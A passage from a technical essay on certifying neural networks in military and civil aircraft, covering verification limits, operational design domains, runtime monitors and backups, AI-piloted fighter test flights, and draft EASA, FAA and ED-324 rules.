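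Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but its answers for many images still can't be proved correct. One such network classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that the answer would stay correct for 66.0% if each pixel changed by up to two brightness levels out of 255. For a network trained for changes of up to eight levels, 57.2% were classified correctly and 35.5% were proved.

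Verifiers can themselves contain errors. The winning tool gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers. An applicant who relies on a verifier would have to qualify it or check its proofs independently, and also account for rounding on the aircraft computer.

### Properties that nobody can write down

A verifier needs a formula for the permitted inputs and another for the required outputs. For ACAS Xu, "straight ahead and approaching" translates into ranges for the five input numbers. Function A should mark an aircraft in every image that shows one, but no formula picks out those images, for the same reason that nobody can program the detector by hand. Gariel and colleagues say it is similarly difficult or impossible to specify formally that a network must perform well in any weather.

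Researchers therefore prove narrower properties. The most common is local robustness, which Katz and colleagues define as

largest change to any pixel ≤ ε ⇒ same label as for the original image

A proof that allows each pixel of a 64-by-64 greyscale image to change by at most one brightness level covers up to 3⁴⁰⁹⁶ images, or about 10¹⁹⁵⁴. This is far more than anyone could test, but still a negligible share of the 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible images. Two photographs of the same aircraft taken a second apart usually differ by much more than one level. The proof shows only that the network gives all the covered images the same label, which may be wrong.

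Verifiers can handle some real-life changes, such as camera movements, but the ranges are small. One set of checks in the competition uses movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

A different approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. In one of the competition's benchmarks, this network draws the view from a taxiing aircraft, and a controller network uses the view to steer. Together they form one network with only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Several tools determined whether the output stayed within set limits in all 60 checks. The results apply only to images the generator can draw, so engineers would need separate evidence that these resemble what a real camera sees.

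Language has the same difficulty. Another benchmark converts sentences into lists of 30 numbers and draws a box around the lists for several wordings of the same sentence. The verifier checks whether a small network assigns every point in the box to the same class. The best tools proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. However, a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, and a pilot's wording may fall outside the box. For Function C, the language model, such a proof would not show that every way of asking for a left turn produces an order to turn left.

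### Checking one output at a time

When engineers can't prove a property of the whole network, they can estimate how reliable each output is. DEM, the method of Katz and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Run the network on the image and record its label.
2. Make 1,000 copies of the image and change each pixel at random by up to ε.
3. Run the network on the copies and count how many get the same label.
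4. Accept the label if the count is above a threshold, and otherwise refer the image to a person.

The idea is that a manipulated image often lies in a small region of misclassified inputs, so many nearby images get a different label. The researchers chose ε and the threshold separately for each class, using genuine and manipulated examples.

Katz and colleagues tested DEM on two networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. It detected between 86% and 99% of the manipulated images, depending on the class and the network. It also rejected many genuine ones, including about half of the cat photographs. They say that overall these results do not meet aerospace standards.

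The test also does not show whether DEM catches ordinary mistakes, because the researchers first removed all the photographs that the networks misclassified without any manipulation. If Function A misclassifies a distant bird as an aircraft, it may make the same mistake on nearly all the copies, and DEM would accept the label.

DEM would also be hard to use in a fighter. It needs 1,000 extra runs of the network for each image. Those runs took under three milliseconds for the small photographs, but they would overload a computer that can barely process each camera image once. Even if DEM rejected only 1% of the labels, the pilot would have to check an image every five seconds.

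### The operational design domain

All these claims must be limited to the operational design domain, the declared range of conditions in which a machine-learning component is designed to work. For an aircraft detector, Gariel and colleagues would define it by location, weather, time of day, amount of traffic, the other aircraft's characteristics and the type of camera. They also ask for the expected proportion of each condition, because an average error rate depends on those proportions.

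"Function A finds 99% of aircraft" then becomes a more precise claim, such as "Function A finds 99% of aircraft between 500 metres and 5 km away, in daylight, with visibility above 10 km". The test data must cover this domain, and the claim does not extend beyond it. Engineers can also use the domain to guide data collection, by comparing the images they have with the conditions they declared. MLEAP's final report recommends using the trained network's errors as well, because they show where the data are still inadequate.

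The number of samples needed for full coverage grows quickly as conditions are added. If engineers divide each of six conditions into four ranges, they get 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Supporting an error rate below 1% in every combination takes 299 error-free samples for each, or about 1.2 million in total. Gariel and colleagues divided 379 test images into four ranges by distance alone, an average of about 95 images per range, and found that their detector did better at short distances than at long ones. Dividing the images further by weather or background would leave even fewer in each group.

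According to EASA's presentation, a domain defined by experts can still contain very unusual data. Function A's domain might include clear daylight but not mention ice on the lens or an aircraft trailing smoke, because nobody thought of them. The aircraft can check its altitude and the time of day against the declared limits, but it needs other methods to detect an unfamiliar image.

In civil aviation, operating rules can help keep an aircraft within the domain, for example by forbidding the use of a detector at night. A fighter pilot has less choice, because the opponent also decides where, when and in what weather they meet. A narrower domain needs less test data, but the pilot then has to do without the function more often.

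## Monitors and backup functions around a network

Tests and proofs cover only some of the situations a network will encounter in flight, so engineers also try to limit the harm a wrong output can do. They add a separate function, called a runtime monitor, that checks the network or the aircraft during flight, and a simple backup that takes over when the aircraft gets too close to a limit. The monitor and the backup are conventional software that meets DO-178C, even if the network does not.

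Control engineers call this the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 paper by Seto and others and to Sha, who in 2001 summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". As Foo explains in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha argued that reliability depends less on diverse components than on one simple component that keeps the critical functions going. By this reasoning, a simple conventional program, if anyone could write one, would be a stronger safeguard than the second network in the airport-sign detector.

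ASTM, a standards organisation, adapted the idea for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and later broadened it to aircraft systems in general. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) presents "run-time assurance" as an alternative to "design-time assurance", which is evidence gathered before release.

### One cycle

Suppose the pilot lets an autopilot fly the manoeuvres that Function B recommends. One cycle then goes as follows:

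1. **The network proposes.** To escape a missile, Function B recommends a dive at an angle of 30° and a speed of 200 metres per second.
2. **The monitor checks.** It reads the height, speed and dive angle from conventional sensors and calculates how much height a safe recovery would need.
3. **The switch decides.** If the aircraft has more height than that, the switch passes on the network's command. Otherwise it connects the backup.
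4. **The backup flies.** It levels the wings and pulls up until the aircraft is climbing.

The monitor's calculation could be

height needed = v × sin γ × t + (v² / a) × (1 − cos γ) + margin

where v is the speed, γ the dive angle, t the delay before the aircraft responds and a the acceleration that bends its path upwards. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 40 m/s² and a margin of 50 metres, the aircraft needs 50 + 134 + 50 = 234 metres. In a 60° dive it needs 637 metres. The monitor must also allow for the network steepening the dive during the delay.

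F3269 adds an input manager, which checks data for validity and consistency before the other safety components use it. Without it, the monitor and the backup could both act on the same faulty height reading.

### What the applicant has to prove

Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, say that in every situation where the network may operate, a monitor must be able to detect the network's misbehaviour and a backup must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, engineers must develop it or prohibit use of the network in that situation. The monitor, switch and backup also need the same assurance level as the function they protect.

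The monitor has to detect the danger in time. In the 30° dive, a further delay of half a second takes another 50 metres and uses up the whole margin. Proving that the monitor will respond soon enough requires analysing its worst-case execution time and sensor errors, both familiar tasks for conventional software.

The backup must be able to keep the aircraft safe in every state in which it can receive control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that it need not do the network's job, so a simple pull-up is enough to avoid the ground. Cima and colleagues warn that finding a safe state may be the hardest part of the design. A taxiing aircraft can brake to a stop, but stopping on a runway may be dangerous. In combat, a fighter that pulls up to avoid the ground may expose itself to the missile it was escaping.

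In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby considers neural networks that learn to fly a damaged aircraft. A conventional backup designed for an intact aircraft may be unable to fly a damaged one, so engineers would have to remove the limits on the network just when it is most active. Rushby considers an automatic switch to such a network impossible to certify and expects that pilots would never use a manual one. A network with a conventional backup is better suited to Rushby's other example, in which the network improves the trim of an intact aircraft while crude but safe controllers stand by.

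Needless takeovers must also be rare. A monitor that checks 20 times per second makes 72,000 checks per hour. If one in 100,000 raises a false alarm, the backup interrupts the pilot's manoeuvre about every 1.4 hours. A larger safety margin causes more interruptions. The system can also "chatter", switching back and forth near the limit. Engineers can prevent this by returning control to the network only well above the limit, for example at 400 metres instead of 234. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another remedy, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary takeovers.

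Monitors can issue conflicting commands. If a ground monitor commands a climb while a collision monitor commands a descent, the switch needs a single instruction. F3269 requires a clear order of priority but leaves its design to the applicant, and Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on this problem.

If the applicant can prove all this, the safeguard may also help with the failure rate. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, argues that a monitor derived from a formally analysed safety case can be "possibly perfect", which permits a calculation from the chance of a flaw, as for DO-178C software. A cautious version assumes that a flawed safeguard never works:

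accident rate ≤ rate of dangerous proposals × probability that the safeguard is flawed

The quality of the network matters even with a good monitor. If the network makes a dangerous proposal once in 100 hours, and assessors put the chance of a flaw in the monitor, switch or backup at one in 10,000, the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁶ per hour. To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour with the same safeguard, the network could make a dangerous proposal only once in 100,000 hours.

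### One check for several kinds of error

The monitor compares the aircraft's height with the height needed for recovery, whatever caused the dive. A language model may have randomly sampled a bad token, a processor's rounding may have reversed a near-tie between two outputs, or an unfamiliar image may have caused the network to produce a wrong output. The monitor also works without anyone inspecting the network's weights. If the output is late, a watchdog timer can trigger the same backup.

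Nagarajan and colleagues list "potential non-deterministic or unexpected behavior" among the hazards that run-time assurance can reduce. The network may still give different outputs for the same input, but the monitor is a deterministic program with a written requirement and repeatable tests. F3269 is also meant to let manufacturers update the network after the first certification with little further approval work, which would help a fighter aircraft whose opponents change their tactics.

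These safeguards depend on limits that a simple program can calculate, such as ground clearance, speed and the boundary of closed airspace. Such a program can't check whether a threat ranking is correct. If Function B recommends turning away from the less dangerous of two missiles, the turn may stay within every height and speed limit and still get the pilot killed. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in road vehicles, where most runtime filters prevent collisions and keep the car on the road. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves enough of the budget to finish the mission and avoids restricted regions. A fighter's monitor could check fuel in the same way, but that wouldn't show whether a target was the right one.

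Cima and colleagues object to relying on monitors even for some physical dangers. A monitor that recognises another aircraft on the runway may have to be as complex as the network it checks, and they argue that engineers would then do better to put that complexity into the network itself. Even a perfect monitor, they add, would detect failures without guaranteeing that the network does its job. They also note that EASA does not recognise the 2017 edition of F3269 as an acceptable means of compliance. In their view, the network, its tracking software and its detector of unfamiliar inputs should together keep a high assurance level even when there is an outside safeguard.

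Their objection is strongest where the danger is hard to perceive. They accept that the design can work for an automated taxiing system whose network finds the centreline. There, a monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far, or if a conventional image-processing program gives a different result from the network. The designers also added a detector of unfamiliar images, but did not rely on it to enforce safety.

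### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also examine the input and reject images that differ from the training data. Cima and colleagues explain that this is difficult because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, too many for most statistical tests. Engineers therefore reduce the image to a few measurements, such as brightness and contrast, or train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image differs from the training data.

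An abnormal measurement shows that an image is unusual, but an unfamiliar image can also have normal measurements. For example, an image of an aircraft trailing smoke can have ordinary brightness and contrast. Correcting the image beforehand can also hide a problem, because brightening a dark picture doesn't restore detail the camera failed to capture. Cima and colleagues ask engineers to quantify the probability that the detector misses an unfamiliar input, which requires a representative sample of images that nobody anticipated.

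The network's own confidence is not a reliable substitute for a monitor. In a well-calibrated network, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct, but modern networks are often miscalibrated. Engineers can use validation data to correct the confidence values, though the correction may not hold for unfamiliar images.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well three monitors work for a network that finds runways in simulated landing images. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the declared approach path. The second checks four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges. The third compares values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections. On 2,212 test images, the network was wrong in 20.2% of cases,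 partly because the researchers required its box to match the runway closely. The following shares are calculated from their results:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Network's errors caught | Images rejected although the network was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 15.0% |
| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 20% | 6.6% |
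| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8% of the images but caught only slightly more than the roughly 41% of errors that random rejection would have caught. The network was wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted. The third monitor was the most selective and caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would have. The comparison is a little unfair to the position check, which is meant to reject conditions the network was not designed for, even when the network is right. But Dario and colleagues themselves conclude that the monitors reject too many images for safety-critical use.

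They also tested artificially degraded images. With moderate defocus, the network was wrong on 42% of images, and the image-property monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. With another kind of blur, it caught only 16% of the errors. A smeared lens could therefore either make the detector unusable or leave most of its errors undetected.

Other monitors look more promising on easier tests. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, note that EASA's guidance calls for monitoring the input, the output and the system's internal picture of the situation. They broke down the internal values of a runway network into 512 recurring patterns, many of which respond to runway features such as edges and threshold markings. Given one image with a runway and one in which all four runway corners were out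 of view, a monitor that checked for 34 of the 512 patterns would give the image with the runway the higher score about 96% of the time.

That test checks only whether a runway is in view, not whether the network has located it correctly. According to Valentin and colleagues, an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. They also warn that if all their image sources share a feature, such as clear skies, the method could wrongly treat it as part of the runway.

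A consistency check addresses wrong positions more directly. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses the known geometry of the runway to test whether the predicted points fit together. When the researchers shifted some predicted points by 184 metres, the check separated these cases from normal ones. The check would help less if all the points moved together to match another possible aircraft position.

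### AI agents in fighter aircraft

Military test flights show how much engineers can do with protections outside the network. The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 operated by the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that it made 21 test flights with learned agents, during which the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. DefenseScoop (2024) dates the flights to between December 2022 and September 2023.

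The agents fought simulated dogfights against human-piloted F-16s, coming within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent independently but never needed to during the dogfights. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft were about one second apart, so a pilot's reactions could hardly have been enough of a safeguard on their own.

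Kohler writes that the X-62A flights proved that "non-deterministic" AI could be used safely, but does not say whether the agents' outputs varied for identical inputs. Kohler attributes the earlier ban on machine learning to high risk and a lack of independent control. The X-62A provided that control without anyone having to make the agents more deterministic.

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the X-62 VISTA's "safety trip system" lets engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that engineers corrected and reloaded code within hours during missile evasion trials, which covered more than 100 test points. The Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* describes another test, of enhanced safety rules that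 stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by their users.

In the latest campaign, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but does not mention how often a safety pilot or an automatic limit intervened.

Centaur, an agent made by the German defence company Helsing, has flown a Swedish Gripen E. Helsing (2025) reports flights on 28 May and 3 June 2025 in which the pilot gave Centaur full control for combat beyond visual range. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

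The Gripen E keeps its flight-critical software separate from its mission software. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* reports that this let engineers install and change the Centaur AI agent without affecting the certification of the flight-critical systems. Saab, the aircraft's manufacturer, says in ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025) that the fighter can fly with the agent outside military test ranges. Saab also said the AI would not run on a separate computer, according to Shephard Media's *Saab partners with Helsing to get AI on Gripen E aircraft*. If the AI shares a computer with other programs, the separation has to cover memory and processing time so that a busy network cannot delay the other programs.

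These flights are good evidence that pilots can let uncertified, frequently changing software manoeuvre a fighter if independent functions and a safety pilot can stop it, but they are weak evidence for certifying the agents. Because the X-62A team kept changing the software, the 21 flights did not test one finished version. Even if all 27 intercepts succeeded with the same agent under independent conditions, they would rule out only failure rates above about 10%, with 95% confidence. The safety pilots did not have to intervene in the dogfights, so those flights did not test an emergency takeover.

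Separation also protects only the systems kept apart from the network. The Gripen's flight controls can keep working while Centaur prompts the pilot to fire at the wrong aircraft.

### The design applied to Functions A, B and C

Conventional software can monitor Function A, the aircraft detector, by checking the declared operating limits, testing the image quality and comparing the detections with radar. The backup is a display that shows only radar detections and warns that the camera detector is unavailable.

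In their hazard assessment for a civil traffic detector that advises the pilot, Cima and colleagues grade a total loss of the function as minor if the system warns the crew, but as hazardous if it gives no warning and another aircraft poses a threat. A monitor can therefore make a failure less severe without preventing it, as long as the pilot still has time to look for traffic. But if the monitor needlessly rejects nearly a third of all images, the pilot will learn to ignore the warning or switch the detector off.

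The comparison with radar must not delete every aircraft that only the camera sees, because the camera is there to find them. The display could mark them as unconfirmed instead. If both sensors miss an aircraft, the comparison does not detect the error.

**Function B** recommends responses to threats, and its manoeuvres and rankings need to be treated separately. A monitor can block a turn that would hit the ground, overstress the aircraft or use too much fuel. For the ranking, it can enforce a few obvious rules, such as placing a missile five seconds away above an aircraft 100 kilometres away. The backup could sort threats by estimated time to impact, which is crude but predictable, and the pilot can learn its weaknesses. None of these checks can establish which of two similar missiles is more dangerous, so the ranking still needs its own evidence.

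**Function C**, the language model, can have a monitor on each side of the radio link. The fighter checks the order's format and airspace, then each wingman checks that it can carry out the order without hitting the ground or running out of fuel. If a check fails, the pilot can choose an order from a fixed menu.

Free-text answers have no comparable safeguard. A monitor can compare a quoted flap setting with the manual, but it has no simple rule for judging advice on whether to continue an attack. A second language model could review the answer, but engineers would then need evidence that its judgements are right, as they did for the first model.

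## What the draft aviation rules for machine learning ask

Monitors limit the harm a network can do, but authorities still have to decide what evidence to require about the network itself. The main civil documents on this question are recent and unfinished. EASA published a first set of proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out a strategy but no detailed rules.

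SAE and EUROCAE's joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is late. The committee's slides (SAE International & EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) gave a target date of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA calls the additional evidence learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes the agency's definition. The applicant must show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in "a data-driven learning process". The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new inputs and be robust. DO-178C already requires engineers to look for mistakes in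 requirements, design and code, and learning assurance extends the search to data and training.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm runs back up from tests of the code to tests of the aircraft. EASA adds a second V for the data and the model, which makes a W. For Function A, the aircraft detector, the work would go roughly as follows:

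1. **Requirements.** Engineers derive Function A's requirements from those of the aircraft and declare its operational design domain. They also define the "machine learning constituent", meaning the network together with the processing of its inputs and outputs.
2. **Data.** They collect and label images, check them against written quality requirements, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
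3. **Training.** They train the network and record how they produced each version.
4. **Verification of the trained network.** They measure its performance, generalisation and robustness on independent data.
5. **Implementation.** They convert the network into code or circuits for the aircraft computer, and develop these under DO-178C or its hardware counterpart, DO-254.
6. **Verification in the system.** They check that the conversion has preserved the measured performance, then test the whole function against its requirements.

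Steps 2 to 4 are new, while step 5 is ordinary software and hardware assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that testing a single piece of software or hardware can't show whether the converted network still matches the trained one. For example, colour channels can get swapped between two programs that each follow their own specification.

The FAA makes a similar division in its roadmap, calling a trained model "just a mathematical function" and its implementation "entirely traditional". In the small warning network with the units Far and Near, the function is the formula for the score, Far − 3 × Near. Engineers can use DO-178C to show that the aircraft computes this formula correctly and on time, but not that −3 is a good weight. Rounding and timing therefore fall mostly under the existing standards, while unreadable weights and untested inputs need the new evidence. The two parts are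 not fully separate, because storing the weights in 8 bits changes the function itself. Engineers have to repeat some measurements from step 4 afterwards.

### Repeatability and timing

In its roadmap, the FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which stays the same in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. It describes learned AI as "fixed and deterministic algorithms", so by its account a frozen network is deterministic. Yet it later calls for testing tools "compatible with the stochastic nature of AI". That passage is about tracing requirements, and randomness is not what makes that difficult.

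Bezzecchi and colleagues are more careful. They describe a network's outputs as probabilistic, because the outputs reflect statistical patterns in the training data, but "neither random nor unpredictable". The claim about predictability goes too far, since a network can fail on an image that looks ordinary to its testers.

The ED-324 committee treats a deployed model as software, which is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. Software can still be approved with known faults on record. Even a good detection model misses some aircraft, so "correct" can only mean meeting a requirement that states how many misses are acceptable.

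This approach doesn't require training to be repeatable. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the fixed model that will fly. Applicants have to qualify the training tools only if they claim credit for them. In its conference paper, EASA applies the same principle to AI tools in general, saying that a tool may need no qualification if someone independently verifies all of its output.

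The existing standards still govern timing. The FAA's roadmap sets no time limit for networks, and ED-324 leaves the running code under DO-178C and DO-254. Function A's deadline of 50 milliseconds would be one of the function's own requirements, and the evidence that it meets the deadline would come from worst-case analysis and from following the guidance on multicore processors.

The ED-324 committee's slides also classify the supporting hardware, including graphics processors, as "random hardware". This presumably means engineers give it a failure rate, as they do for other parts. A failure rate measures how often a chip breaks, so it doesn't cover a chip that works as designed but adds numbers in a different order or waits for memory. EASA's position on platform changes helps here, because engineers who change the computer or its software must work out which evidence to renew.

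### Performance in place of traceability

EASA asks applicants to quantify how well a network generalises. For Function A, a suitable claim might be that it misses at most 3% of aircraft in its declared conditions, with 95% confidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to support such claims with extensive testing and theoretical analysis. For large networks, applicants will have to rely mostly on testing, because MLEAP's theoretical bounds for deep networks were inconclusive.

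The FAA has described to industry six characteristics of a trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA expects applicants to write requirements for each characteristic and show that the deployed system meets them. The examples for Function A are invented.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for Function A |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the data | Share of labelled aircraft marked within two pixels |
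| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | What it marks by day, and what it marks at night if the domain is daylight only |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of the error in use | Share of aircraft it will miss in flight |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that it misses no more than 3% |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input is disturbed | Shift of a marked position when every pixel becomes 1% brighter |
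| Data completeness | Data cover all valid inputs | Images for every declared distance, light and type of weather |

The definition of behaviour has a gap. It counts any output as intended if the input is inside the domain and unintended if the input is outside it, regardless of whether the output is correct. The small warning network gives no warning when another aircraft is within half a kilometre. If its domain runs from 0 to 10 km, this failure counts as intended behaviour. It would have to show up as expected error, but with test distances spread evenly over the domain, the error rate would be only 5%. The rate would be even lower with few tests at short range, where the pilot most needs the warning.

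EASA's approach has a similar weakness, because an output can occur within the declared operating conditions and still be wrong. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blogger's guide to the foreword and introduction of Proposed Issue 03, explains that EASA uses these conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers who can't connect an output to a requirement can at least show that it occurred within the declared conditions. According to the guide, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty".

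Regulators also want people to understand the outputs as far as possible. EASA distinguishes what engineers and investigators need to know from what a pilot needs to know while using the system. For a network that processes camera images, an engineer might use a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. It can show that Function A reacted to a cloud instead of an aircraft, but each heatmap explains only one image. Where engineers can't fully understand the outputs, EASA expects additional safety measures.

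The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on EASA's framework and finds that existing specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover machine learning. It says opaqueness makes models "look like unverifiable black boxes".

Engineers normally list the ways in which each part can fail and work out the effects, but the FAA says that because of this opacity, a learned model's anomalous behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable". It suggests extensive stress tests of the model, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI, and Paul and colleagues also found it the hardest property to argue.

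The FAA does not yet assume that monitors solve the problem. In its research plans, it asks why engineers would use a system only as a backup if that system can guarantee safe performance. The answer is easy for ground avoidance, because a pull-up is safe but does not carry out the mission. The FAA also asks whether the monitor's model is right and how confident anyone can be in the backup. An applicant would have to answer both questions with evidence.

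### Learning after release and reinforcement learning

EASA and the FAA both exclude learning in flight for now. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that under NPA 2025-07 models would have to learn offline and new versions would have to go through controlled, documented changes. Organisations would also have to monitor performance in service, which can reveal that conditions no longer match those in the test data.

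According to the FAA, nobody can qualify every version of a system that keeps learning, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. This might require new regulations, such as rules on recurrent certification. In 2024 the FAA expected such systems to stay at an early research stage for more than three years.

Developers can still produce updates on the ground, but each version needs its own assurance. The FAA recognises that this limits how often they can release updates, and wants methods that keep the effort of assuring a revision in proportion to the change. Such methods would matter a great deal for Function B, which ranks threats and has to be updated for new missiles and tactics.

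People often confuse reinforcement learning with learning in flight, but it can be completed before the aircraft enters service. A program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Function B could learn from millions of simulated engagements which responses help the aircraft survive, and engineers could then freeze it so that it always gives the same output for the same input. But it would have no test set with known right answers, unlike a detector trained by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples. Engineers would have to judge the network by its results in simulation and show that the simulator resembles combat.

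The drafts differ on whether to cover this method:

- Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) describes the scope of NPA 2025-07 as including supervised and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels.
- EASA (2026) adds reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03, on which it accepted comments until 12 August 2026. According to mefby, assurance then extends to the training scenarios as well as the data.
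- The first issue of ED-324 is to cover only supervised learning before release. A second issue will add other methods, and EUROCAE plans a report on the gaps for reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027.

### Language models

Function C, the language model, fits these documents less well than the other two functions do. The first issue of ED-324 probably excludes it, because language models learn mainly by predicting the next token in unlabelled text. EASA's Proposed Issue 03 covers language models. According to mefby, the proposal would even allow ready-made ones, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance.

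Learning assurance depends on control of the training data, which makes ready-made models a problem. A manufacturer that adapts a downloaded model for a fighter can document its own additional training, but usually can't inspect the vast amount of text the original developer used. It would have to replace much of the evidence from steps 2 and 3 of the W with tests of the finished model. Greedy decoding would greatly reduce the number of test runs, because each case would need only one.

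EASA's classification of language models is also debatable. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* appears to give them as an example of hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with reasoning from stored rules or knowledge. This description fits Function C together with its manuals and order checker, but the language model alone is a neural network, and its answers don't come from rules an engineer could check.

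Practical experience is at an early stage. EASA reports that the Lufthansa Group has investigated a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model, under an arrangement with the agency to explore new technology. The FAA's roadmap discusses language models as tools on the ground, such as for helping with software tests and finding gaps in safety reports. It warns that they can generate false material, which matters less if an engineer checks every result before using it.

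### Differences between the authorities

Bezzecchi and colleagues contrast EASA's plan to write general guidance first with the FAA's preference for learning from individual projects. Their example of such a project is the Recommended Cruise Level function by Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. The function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results to the FAA, and they agreed on how the company would show compliance at level D.

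This agreement shows that an authority can accept a neural network. But it is a favourable example, because the pilot can ignore the advice and engineers can presumably run the original algorithm to find the right answer for any test case, whereas Function A has no such algorithm.

Both authorities start with less critical functions. EASA will not at first accept machine-learning components that contain items at level A or B, and the ED-324 committee could not agree on initial guidance for those levels. The FAA wants to begin at level D, but says that on small drones level D may be appropriate even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. In 2024 it thought harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

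The FAA and EASA disagree about what a standard should examine. The FAA objects that ED-324 concentrates on the development process instead of the deployed model. This objection has some force, because a careful process can still produce a network that fails on head-on aircraft. But tests of the finished model reveal little about conditions missing from the test data, and records of how engineers collected the data can expose those gaps. EASA's main concern is whether the standard will be ready in time for its own rules. If the two authorities don't agree, manufacturers may have to certify the same system twice.

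The FAA's schedule is also uncertain. In its roadmap, the FAA planned papers on stable policy for particular uses for early 2026 but gave no date for general advisory circulars. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, although some policy may already have been final or still in preparation.

### Objections from pilots and gaps in the drafts

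The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view than EASA. In Halldale's article, it calls "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude Function A however well it performed, because nobody can trace how its millions of weights produce an output. The association also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and warns that a model may give a made-up answer outside its operating limits without any warning to the user.

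Proposed Issue 03 could widen this disagreement. According to mefby, EASA proposes to lower the required assurance level by one if an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though not for the most catastrophic failures. For example, level C might be enough for a detector whose dangerous error rate would normally call for level B, if it prevents many more collisions than it causes. The argument is reasonable if engineers can measure the benefit, but they would have to measure it with the same incomplete data that make the network hard to certify.

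The first issue of ED-324 leaves out information security and human factors, for which EUROCAE is preparing separate reports. Security matters because Murray's altered weights barely changed a network's accuracy but made some of its safety guarantees false, so the applicant has to protect the weight file as well as test it. Human factors matter because several safeguards for Functions B and C depend on a pilot noticing a mistake, and EASA warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

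### Military aircraft

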